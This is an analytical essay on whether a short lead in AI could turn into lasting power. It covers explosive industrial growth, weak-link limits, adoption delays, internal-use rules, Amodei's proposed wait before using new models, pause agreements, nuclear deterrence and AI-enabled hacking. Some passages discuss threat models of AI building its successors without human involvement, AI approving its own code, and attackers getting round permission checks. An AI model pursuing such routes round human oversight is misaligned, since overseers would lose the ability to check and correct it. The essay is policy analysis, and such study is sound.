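Forethought also expects an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots can do nearly all the work of mining, building and manufacturing. Today, a company that buys more machines eventually runs short of people to use them. If robots could build and run factories that made more robots, the workforce would grow along with the machines.

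The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, according to Hanson's *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* on Overcoming Bias. Forethought thinks a fully automated industry could double its output every few years, or even every few months, if factories and robots were built as fast as they are today. It adds that industry might one day double within days or weeks, since living things can copy themselves that fast. The table shows how much difference these growth rates would make over a six-month lead.

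| Time to double | Growth in six months |
|---|---|
| 15 years | 2% |
| 3 years | 12% |
| 1 year | 41% |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 week | 67 million times |

Mines and power stations could not supply enough materials and energy to sustain the last of these rates for six months. If the leader's industry doubled every three months, its starting size would matter a great deal. A company that owned a thousandth of the world's industry would need ten doublings, or two and a half years, to reach the size of today's world industry, and its rivals would have robots of their own long before then.

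This growth would also take time to begin. Forethought compares the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person", though they are improving quickly. People would have to help build the first good robots. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* divides the process into three stages: AI directing human workers, then machines that can reproduce themselves without people, and finally manufacturing that places individual atoms. A leader only six months ahead would probably spend that time in the first stage.

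That stage could still achieve a lot, because many existing factories can make a new product if given a good design and clear instructions. In 2020 General Motors began making ventilators designed by Ventec, a small company, at an electronics plant in Indiana. Together they delivered 30,000 in under five months. However, Ventec's ventilator already worked, and suppliers knew how to make its parts. A new kind of robot might need motors or sensors that no factory yet produces.

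### The slowest necessary task

Economists who doubt that AI will soon cause explosive growth often point to *weak links*, the tasks that hold back everything else. For example, a car with a perfect engine but no wheels is of little use. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this idea to the whole economy. It uses the same kind of formula that Whitfill and Wu used for chips and research labour, but with every task in the economy as an input. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, unlimited amounts of some tasks cannot make up for a shortage of others.

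Suppose machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *w* of the economy, and nothing else changed. Total output would then rise by this factor:

(1 ÷ (1 − w))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3, which means that more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so at that value infinitely good software would raise output by about 1%. By their estimate, about a third of the economy is work that people could do remotely at a computer, and doing all of it infinitely well would raise output by less than a fifth.

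| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | Output if σ is 0.3 | If σ is 0.5 | If σ is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All computer-based work (a third) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Everything except a twentieth | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

As the last row shows, the choice of σ matters a lot once machines do most of the work. Jones and Tonetti base their σ on estimates of how easily firms can swap workers for machines. Davidson objects to using such estimates for AI research because the balance between workers and machines has never changed as much as AI might change it, and the same objection applies here.

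The history of computers suggests that computing does not easily replace other things. Since the 1970s the number of transistors on a chip has grown about 50-million-fold, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. If computing were an easy substitute, businesses should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper.

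Jones and Tonetti also simulated future growth, letting automation speed up both production and the search for new ideas. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, American growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is above 6% by 2030 and close to 10% by 2040. It then becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

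These forecasts depend on the past pace of automation, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT. On their main estimates, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. They also warn that their paper is a draft and its numbers may change. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor gives the fastest scenario's growth rate for 2040 as 13%, but expects at least 30% on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow.

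Forethought and the economists Jones and Tonetti both describe growth exploding once machines can do every necessary task. They disagree mainly about how long the last few tasks will take to automate. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may go on doing some work for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or negotiating a delicate business deal.

Only some of these tasks matter to a leader trying to expand quickly. Building a chip plant takes electricians, for example, but not kindergarten teachers. A company could also pay electricians to leave other jobs, which would help its factory a lot while adding little to national output. So the economy might grow by only 3% in a year when one company greatly increased its production. The slowest step in the leader's supply chain would still limit how fast it could expand.

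### What needs no new hardware

A leader could avoid most of these delays, and do more with a six-month lead, by working with machines that already exist. It can copy a program to millions of computers in a day, test an attack on software in seconds, and send a different message to every voter in a country. It can also trade on financial markets after building only a connection to an exchange.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay AI's benefits but could bring its harms sooner. Machines have to improve nearly every link in the chain to make an economy more productive, but someone who wants to do damage has to break only one. Jones gives the examples of hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory. Large economic gains could therefore be decades away even when serious damage is possible within months.

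Digital work has delays too. An attacker may find a flaw in seconds but be unable to use it if a bank requires two people to approve a transfer or an operator has to turn a physical key. In Luuk's simulation of software research, waiting for permission at ten important steps reduced the superintelligence's advantage over an ordinary researcher from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The waiting set the superintelligence back more because it had been wasting so little time on bad ideas. But an attacker who finds a way round the permission system does not have to wait.

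Persuasion and finance also depend on other people. AI can write a million messages at once, but the people who receive them may ignore them or hear a different view from a friend. A trader who buys many of one company's shares pushes up the price, so good predictions cannot produce unlimited profits.

Even so, money can shorten the wait for hardware. A company that had earned billions in a few months could rent other firms' chips or buy a working factory instead of spending three to five years on a new one. It would still need owners who were willing to sell and governments that would allow the sale.

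## How much would companies, customers and governments slow things down?

Even a company that builds nothing new has to wait for other people. Customers must trust a product before they rely on it, programmers must check code before they release it, and governments can forbid a sale. These delays can easily last longer than a six-month lead. But they slow the AI that a company sells much more than the AI it uses for its own research.

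### Adoption at human speed

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI normal in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which means it can be important but still has to go through the same stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People and firms then decide whether to adopt the products. *Diffusion*, the spread of a technology through the economy, takes longer still, because firms have to change how they work. Each stage can only go so fast, so they expect the largest effects of AI to take decades.

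Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after firms gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their buildings to suit the flow of work.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan reported that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That was enough to raise labour productivity by less than one percentage point. The figures are from before coding agents became common, so use at work is probably higher now.

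Slow adoption limits what customers gain from AI, but a developer can use AI in its own research without waiting for customers to adopt it. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their new systems internally first, so a company could automate much of its research before anyone outside knew. It would still need money, but investors already provide most of that.

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) says many people now expect very capable AI soon but still expect the world to change slowly. She suggests measuring a takeoff by its effect on physical technology. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old pace, fields such as batteries and robotics would make each year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. By this measure, a takeoff could be slow even if AI was improving extremely fast inside a data centre.

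In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk, Narayanan said that his earlier account holds unless a future development, such as *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI, breaks the pattern. He did not think any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

In September 2026 Narayanan responded to people who saw signs of an intelligence explosion in Anthropic's figures on automated research. He argued that a company can automate every task it can specify and still need people for the essential but hard-to-describe work in between. Many software teams already let AI write nearly all their code, yet they release products only moderately faster. He also noted that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar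 ideas.

He added that needing people is good because it keeps them in control, and that a fully closed loop of AI building AI could end that need. He and Kapoor had explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. But his exception narrows the disagreement. Both sides can accept that hospitals and law firms will adopt AI slowly, and they still disagree about whether AI companies will go on needing people for research.

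### Where the extra work piles up

Software firms offer the best evidence so far on what happens when AI speeds up one part of a job. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. A 30% rise in releases is what one would expect if coding had taken about 36% of the time needed for a release and everything else had continued at its old speed.

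*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the firm did not have to undo a larger share of them later. So a determined employer can get much more work through its checks without an obvious loss of quality. But a proposed change is only a step towards a product, so doubling the number of changes may not make the product twice as good.

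The backlog is much larger where one organisation finds problems and others have to fix them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws that AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the total had a recorded fix. For each report, a maintainer, who is often a volunteer, has to confirm the flaw, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and persuade users to install it.

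An AI company has more control over its own checks than over thousands of outside maintainers. It could remove the delay in a day by letting AI approve the code that AI writes, but more mistakes would go undetected. Chan and colleagues also warn that people who do less of the research may lose the expertise they need to notice problems. A leading company that believed a rival was close behind would have a strong reason to take those risks.

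### Rules for models that nobody outside has seen

Most AI laws apply once a company offers a model to others. Three sets of rules for the largest developers also cover some internal use.

| Rules | What developers must do about internal use | What the rules leave out |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. Review the risks when deciding to use a model extensively. Send the state a summary of the assessments, normally every three months | The state does not have to approve internal use. Developers owe the public a report on a particular model only when they offer it to others |
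| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same, since lawmakers amended the act to resemble California's. Report serious safety incidents within 72 hours | The state does not have to approve internal use |
| The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from 2025 | Companies that sign the code assess serious risks throughout a model's development | Companies owe regulators a full report on a model only when they put it on the European market |

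None of these rules limits how much research a company may hand over to AI. Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting rules either cover internal research poorly or don't specify what companies should measure. A company could therefore tell a state official that it had assessed its risks without disclosing that its research had doubled in speed.

Three months between summaries is also long compared with the time between model releases. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30 day look at frontier AI* (2026) cites a tracker in which the median gap between a leading developer's major releases was 49 days in 2026. A company could finish one model and use it to build another before the next summary was due.

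A presidential order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary government review of models before release, according to R&D World. The order applies to models that show strong hacking skills on a classified test. A 30-day review would take up more than half of a 49-day gap between releases, but a company could keep using the model for its own research during the review.

The American government can also act much faster than its formal rules suggest. In June 2026, seven days after Anthropic's Fable went offline, *AI #173*, a weekly newsletter, described the Trump administration's terms for its return. Anthropic first had to fix a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. The newsletter called this impossible, because a model good at writing secure code will also be good at finding weaknesses in code.

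Halting sales in this way can cost the leader a lot of money and still preserve its lead. Rivals can't distil a model that is offline or use it for their own research. The leader's own staff can keep using the model unless the halt covers them too.

### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors access to information that the laws don't require the companies to report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings.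 OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assessors can examine the companies' work and publish findings, but the companies have not given them the power to stop a training run or keep a model out of research. They could still affect the length of a lead by warning governments and the public that research is speeding up. METR, for example, estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but Anthropic's redactions kept outsiders from checking much of the estimate.

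Outside audits may soon be common. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but includes no penalties and no limit on speed, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a paper by an economist at Texas A&M University. Audits can make a company more careful, but they don't reduce what it gains from getting ahead.

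### A wait before the next model

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He followed it on November 30 with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for a law. He still opposed a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

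Under Amodei's proposal, a developer that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent AI from building its own successors, one after another, with no human involvement or understanding. The government could also block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, even if the company used it only internally.

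Anthropic has begun a 14-day version as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports that the company has delayed training. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of each wait.

| Length of wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
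|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide ranges around them. For the longer estimate, Lifland generously assumed that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Amodei's rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid it by making many small improvements. The delay in Anthropic's training has even less effect in Lifland's model, where putting off one large training run by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

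Lifland welcomes the proposal but thinks it is far too weak. He expects that learning to build superintelligent AI safely would take many years. Since the American lead over China is much shorter, he wants the United States to pause now and negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14-day wait and considers a case in which extremely capable AI is six generations of models away, so that the waits would total only 12 weeks.

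Others object to any slowdown. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, a critic of an earlier Anthropic proposal said there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never agree to one.

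A rule that makes companies wait is also hard to enforce. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that a company could break the rule by running the new model on chips that nobody monitors. Inspectors would need a verified account of how the company used its computing power, even though the rule does not mention chips.

With such accounts, a government could limit research compute directly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a company that uses 64% of its compute to make AI more capable. They estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The company could use the rest of its compute to serve customers or study safety. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a forum post, rates a cap about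 as good as a deployment lag, or slightly better. It recommends combining them if possible, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect in the long run.

### What a wait does to a three-month lead

The effect on a lead depends on which companies have to wait to use their latest models. Suppose a leader is three months ahead, and each company needs six months to build a new model if its latest one helps from the start. With only the previous model to help, research goes half as fast. A company that has to wait three months does a quarter of the work in that time and needs another 4.5 months to finish, so each generation takes 7.5 months instead of six. The table shows what would happen to the lead with these made-up numbers.

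| Who has to wait three months | Lead after one generation | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Both companies | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Only the leader | 1.5 months | None | The follower is 1.5 months ahead |
| Only the follower | 4.5 months | 6 months | 7.5 months |

If both companies wait, only the capability gap shrinks, but if the leader alone waits, it loses its lead after two generations. A 14-day wait would shorten that lead by only about a week per generation, so it would last about 13 generations.

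An American law would apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but not to Moonshot in China, whose best model is about three months behind. This suggests the outcome in the third row, but *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal.

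The United States could also use its larger supply of chips to make up for the wait. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the country has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that one leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack suggests this advantage might make the company's research only 1.9 times as fast, because extra compute brings diminishing returns.

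If the Chinese company in the example still took six months per generation, the American one would take about 3.2 months without a wait and 4.7 months with one, so it would extend its lead even though it alone had to wait. This would not hold if China pooled its chips in a single project while American companies stayed separate, or if China imported many more chips. Parrack also assumes that a lead isn't worth much if China can steal it, and that a slower pace would give American companies time to improve their security.

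### Why computing power keeps growing during a pause

When a company stops improving its models, chip factories keep making chips and builders keep opening data centres. Research can therefore resume at a faster pace after the pause and make up some of the lost time.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company whose compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the company uses half its compute to improve its AI and takes 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts. If it starts a year later, it has four times as much compute. It can then follow the same path, month by month, with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the difference for safety research.

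It could also go back to using half. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. A company that paused for the first year and then returned to full speed would finish after about 23 months, only about five months later than if it hadn't paused.

The same growth makes an agreement between rival countries harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) treats a follower's progress as the sum of two parts:

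follower's progress each month = its own research + 0.106 × capability gap

The last term represents what the follower learns from the leader, which initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, a follower whose AI is where the leader's was six months earlier needs 12 months to catch up, because there is less left to copy as the gap shrinks.

Now suppose both countries agree to pause, and the follower later restarts in secret. If it restarted at the beginning of the pause, it would still need 12 months to catch up. After two years, both countries have 16 times as much compute, so the follower's own research goes four times as fast. Copying goes no faster, but the follower now needs only 5.7 months to catch up, which gives the leader less than half as long to notice and respond.

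The countries can make up for this by watching each other more closely, until the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to them. In Gan's example, that happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to about 32 months, and doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the start. This result depends on the growth of compute, so an agreement that also limited new chips could last longer.

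Competition between companies matters a great deal in these models. In Gan's paper on racing companies, three competitors get through the takeoff in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule chosen to serve their joint interests. If only one company slows to that rule's pace, its rivals slow down too, but not as much.

Making companies wait before using new models for research could make the world less safe if the rule binds only the leading country. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, making the leader use older models for research lowers the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe but raises the total risk. The wait slows the leader most towards the end of the takeoff, when the follower can catch up, leaving the world with two extremely capable and poorly understood systems instead of one.

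Gan based many of the inputs on the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes at full speed, so the exact number of months means little. The effect of growing compute is more reliable, since it would appear in any model where more chips speed up research.

### Governments as customers and owners

Governments are usually slower than companies to adopt new technology. The American military plans its budgets about two years ahead, and software needs security approval before it can run on classified networks. People who install or maintain it there need security clearances, which can take months. Officers then have to change their plans and training to use it.

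New military units also take time to set up. The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026) reports that a November 30 memo set a target of October 1, 2027 for the command to start work. That is ten months after the memo, even though the leadership wants to move quickly. At that pace, an army that began reorganising when it gained a six-month lead in AI would lose the lead before it finished.

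But an army that has already done this work can switch to a better model much faster. By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If its staff already use one company's AI on its networks, that company's next version may need only new tests. So adopting AI early could matter more than having the best model at a particular time.

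A developer can also lose its government customers. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI, because the company would not let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had six months to switch to other suppliers, and Anthropic went to court. Officials had threatened to make Anthropic comply under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private companies for national defence.

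That threat shows one way a state could take control of a leader's project without buying the company. The state might gain a lot, since it could give the project chips from the leader's rivals, as the White House plans to do in *AI 2027*, and protect it better against spies. But AI companies employ many foreign researchers, who might not get clearances, and other researchers might leave. If a takeover delayed the project by three months, that would erase today's entire American lead over Moonshot.

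A government could instead make the leader share its best model with other companies in the same country. This would end the leader's advantage over its domestic rivals. The country might move further ahead, though, because more teams could use the model for research. Sharing would also give foreign spies more places to steal the model from.

Nobody can say with confidence how likely either step is. In the United States, the government has so far dealt with several competing companies, and China had apparently not merged its AI projects by mid-2026. Officials would also have to learn of the leading company's progress in time to act, and under current rules they depend largely on the company to tell them.

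## Could a temporary lead be turned into lasting power over rivals?

A government that controlled the leading AI project would still have to make other countries obey it, and some of them have nuclear weapons. It could try to disarm its rivals, cripple them by hacking, or grow so much richer that they no longer mattered. The first two might take months, but the third would probably take years, and rivals could use that time to copy the leader or attack it.

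### The claim of a decisive military advantage

One of the boldest military arguments comes from *Situational Awareness* (2024), by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, which could produce a century's worth of military technology in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. The coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's 3,000 or more. Aschenbrenner credits the victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years.

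If an intelligence explosion happened quickly, he adds, a lead of "mere months" could be enough. The first superintelligent systems might shut down a rival's forces by hacking, or use drones to kill every opposing leader. He doesn't think nuclear weapons would protect the rival. Better sensors could find its submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

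The Gulf War is a weaker precedent than it looks. The coalition won with weapons it already had and spent about five months moving them into place. A leader only a few months ahead might have designs for better weapons but no factories that could make them in time. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and its defeat did not give the United States control of the country, which Saddam Hussein ruled for another 12 years.

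### What an attacker would have to find

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence would probably survive. Deterrence depends on a *second-strike capability*, meaning that enough of a country's weapons would survive a nuclear attack for it to strike back with devastating force. A country with this capability can resist a much richer one on anything it cares about enough to risk nuclear war. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, but they have little power to make it do what they want.

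To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy the weapons, stop the order to launch them, or shoot down the missiles.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar is of little use under water, so navies mostly listen for them, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes. But searching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of underwater drones, and a defender could confuse them by playing recordings of a submarine. A single missed submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

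In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks a country with a large AI lead could find submarines. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine. Satellites with lasers could detect even a stationary one down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow it.

China and Russia also keep missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. AI is better suited to this search, because the United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine. AI wouldn't have to locate each truck exactly, since an attacker could use nuclear weapons to destroy everything in a small enough area. But defenders can hang nets over roads, build decoys or drive the trucks faster, all without advanced AI.

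An attacker would not have to destroy every missile if it could shoot down the few it missed. It would have less than 30 minutes to track warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and tell them apart from decoys. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

Pimpale argues that the main obstacle is cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a rival can afford to build more missiles than the other side can stop. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build, because much of the cost is office work. At two American rocket companies, research and development accounts for 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales for another 21% or 22%.

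These figures alone don't support a tenfold cut. Even if AI did all of that work for nothing, 31% to 51% of the companies' costs would remain, so their rockets would be only two or three times cheaper. Parts and assembly would also have to become much cheaper. Pimpale expects this for some components, such as a satellite instrument that can sell for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Even a tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile, and Pimpale's example of a $100,000 interceptor requires a hundredfold cut.

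The attacker could also try to stop the order to retaliate. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to disrupt such a network, and the hardest to assess. Even delaying the order might give the attacker time to find more of its rival's weapons. But some countries have prepared for losing contact with their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if a nuclear strike has destroyed Britain. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically if an attack appeared to have destroyed the country's leadership.

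### An attack that nobody can rehearse

The table shows why an attacker would need to be almost certain of hitting each target. It uses a made-up arsenal of ten submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 110 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.4% | 5.5 |
| 99% | 33% | 1.1 |
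| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each target would probably still miss at least one. It would also struggle to tell whether its real chance was 99% or 99.9%. To be 95% confident that a method fails less than once in a thousand attempts, it would need about 3,000 successful tests in a row. But it can't practise sinking a rival's submarines, and a test break-in to the rival's command network could look like the start of a war. Simulations include only the defences that the attacker knows about. Failures might also occur together, because a decoy that fools the AI once could fool it everywhere.

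Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system had supposedly located every Chinese nuclear weapon. To act on this, the president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons with no safe way to check whether the AI was right.

How certain an attacker must be also depends on how much damage its leaders would accept. Many academics think an attack would be pointless if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through. American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20. A government that feared defeat by a rival's AI more than the loss of two cities might attack without being certain of success. Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles could use smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to attack.

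### If the threat is something new

Most of these arguments concern better versions of what armed forces already do. Winter-Levy accepts that AI might invent methods nobody can anticipate, and Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus". The Washington Times (2025) reported that Jim Mitre of RAND had also warned the US Senate that AI better than humans might bring "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon". Nobody has modelled the effects of such unforeseen weapons, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on today's assessments of deterrence. But these warnings don't show that such a weapon is possible or that anyone could build it within months.

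Winter-Levy's main question is whether AI gives the leader an advantage faster than threatened countries can adapt. Rivals would notice the leader building a new network of satellites or underwater sensors, and would have years to respond. But they might not notice the leader using better AI to analyse data it already had. That is the most worrying possibility for a lead of a few months, because the leader would need no new hardware and its rivals would see no reason to move their weapons. It would work only if existing sensors had recorded enough to show where the weapons were, and the leader's armed forces would also need time to test the system and plan an attack around it.

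### Hacking a country

Hacking suits a short lead better than most kinds of attack, because it requires no factories. But it has so far rarely had much effect on the outcome of a conflict. According to the think tank CNAS (2025), cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, though many experts had expected them to be decisive. Sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, so it is hard to have them ready when an army needs them.

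In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for RAND, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons why hackers have seldom achieved broad and lasting effects: they can't reliably predict what an attack will do, secrecy rules get in their way, and they have too few experts. Sulmeyer expects AI to help most with the shortage of experts, which has been the biggest limit, and so to make cyberattacks much more powerful.

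AI's skill at hacking has grown quickly. The online journal Just Security reports that leading models went from solving almost none of the expert-level problems in one set of tests in mid-2025 to 60% by late autumn. But such tests often leave out people trying to stop the attack. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI has outgrown the simpler tests and that researchers now need to include active defenders.

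Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that AI will favour defenders in the long run. Automated attacks may be faster, but they are more likely to go wrong or give the attacker away, and AI is good at noticing unusual activity on a network. A long-run advantage offers rivals less protection, though, if the leader needs only a few months.

A defender with slightly weaker AI would be exposed for as long as it took to find and fix flaws the leader already knew. Suppose the defender's AI finds the same flaws three months after the leader's does, and fixing them takes another two months. The leader can then exploit each flaw for up to five months. If the lead shrank to one month, the defender would still be exposed for up to three months, so it might gain more from faster repairs than from better AI. It could also keep backups and disconnect its most important machines,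 neither of which requires AI as good as the leader's. These measures might fail if the leader were so far ahead that the defender's AI couldn't recognise its attacks.

Even a very successful cyberattack might give the leader only temporary power. The victim could rebuild its networks, and if it thought the attack was aimed at its nuclear command system, it might launch its missiles while it still could.

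### When a head start keeps growing

A leader could also gain power over its rivals without attacking anyone. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, asks when a temporary lead in AI would permanently limit a rival's ability to compete. In Sytsma's model, two groups of countries have AI that can do all human work. The leader may have better AI, use it more widely, or have more hardware to run it on. When both sides have enough hardware, two equations describe how the first two gaps change:

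change in quality gap = a × quality gap + b × usage gap

change in usage gap = c × quality gap + d × usage gap

The number *a* measures how the quality gap affects its own growth. If *a* is positive, the leader's better AI helps it pull further ahead, as in an intelligence explosion, and if *a* is negative, followers gradually catch up by copying. The number *d* measures the same effect for the usage gap, and Sytsma assumes it is always negative. The numbers *b* and *c* measure how the two gaps affect each other, since wide use of AI produces experience that improves it, and better AI gets wider use.

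The gaps keep growing if *a* is above zero. If *a* is below zero, they grow only if *b* × *c* is larger than *a* × *d*. Suppose *a* and *d* are both −0.2, so that either gap would halve in about three and a half years on its own. Then *a* × *d* is 0.04. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, *b* × *c* is only 0.01 and the leader's advantage fades. In one of Sytsma's examples, *b* and *c* are both 0.9, so *b* × *c* is 0.81 and the advantage grows even though followers copy quickly.

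A hardware shortage slows the leader but doesn't necessarily help the follower. The leader can spend its extra income on more chips, use them to run more AI, learn from the results and earn still more.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different inputs. The higher figures in the table's last column come from runs in which investment responded quickly to differences in productivity.

| Length of the initial head start | Runs in which the gap eventually closed | Runs in which the leader's income was 100 times the follower's within 20 years |
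|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% to 24% | 39% to 46% |
| 6 months | 20% to 22% | 45% to 53% |
| 12 months | 20% to 21% | 46% to 57% |
| 24 months | 20% to 22% | 58% to 62% |

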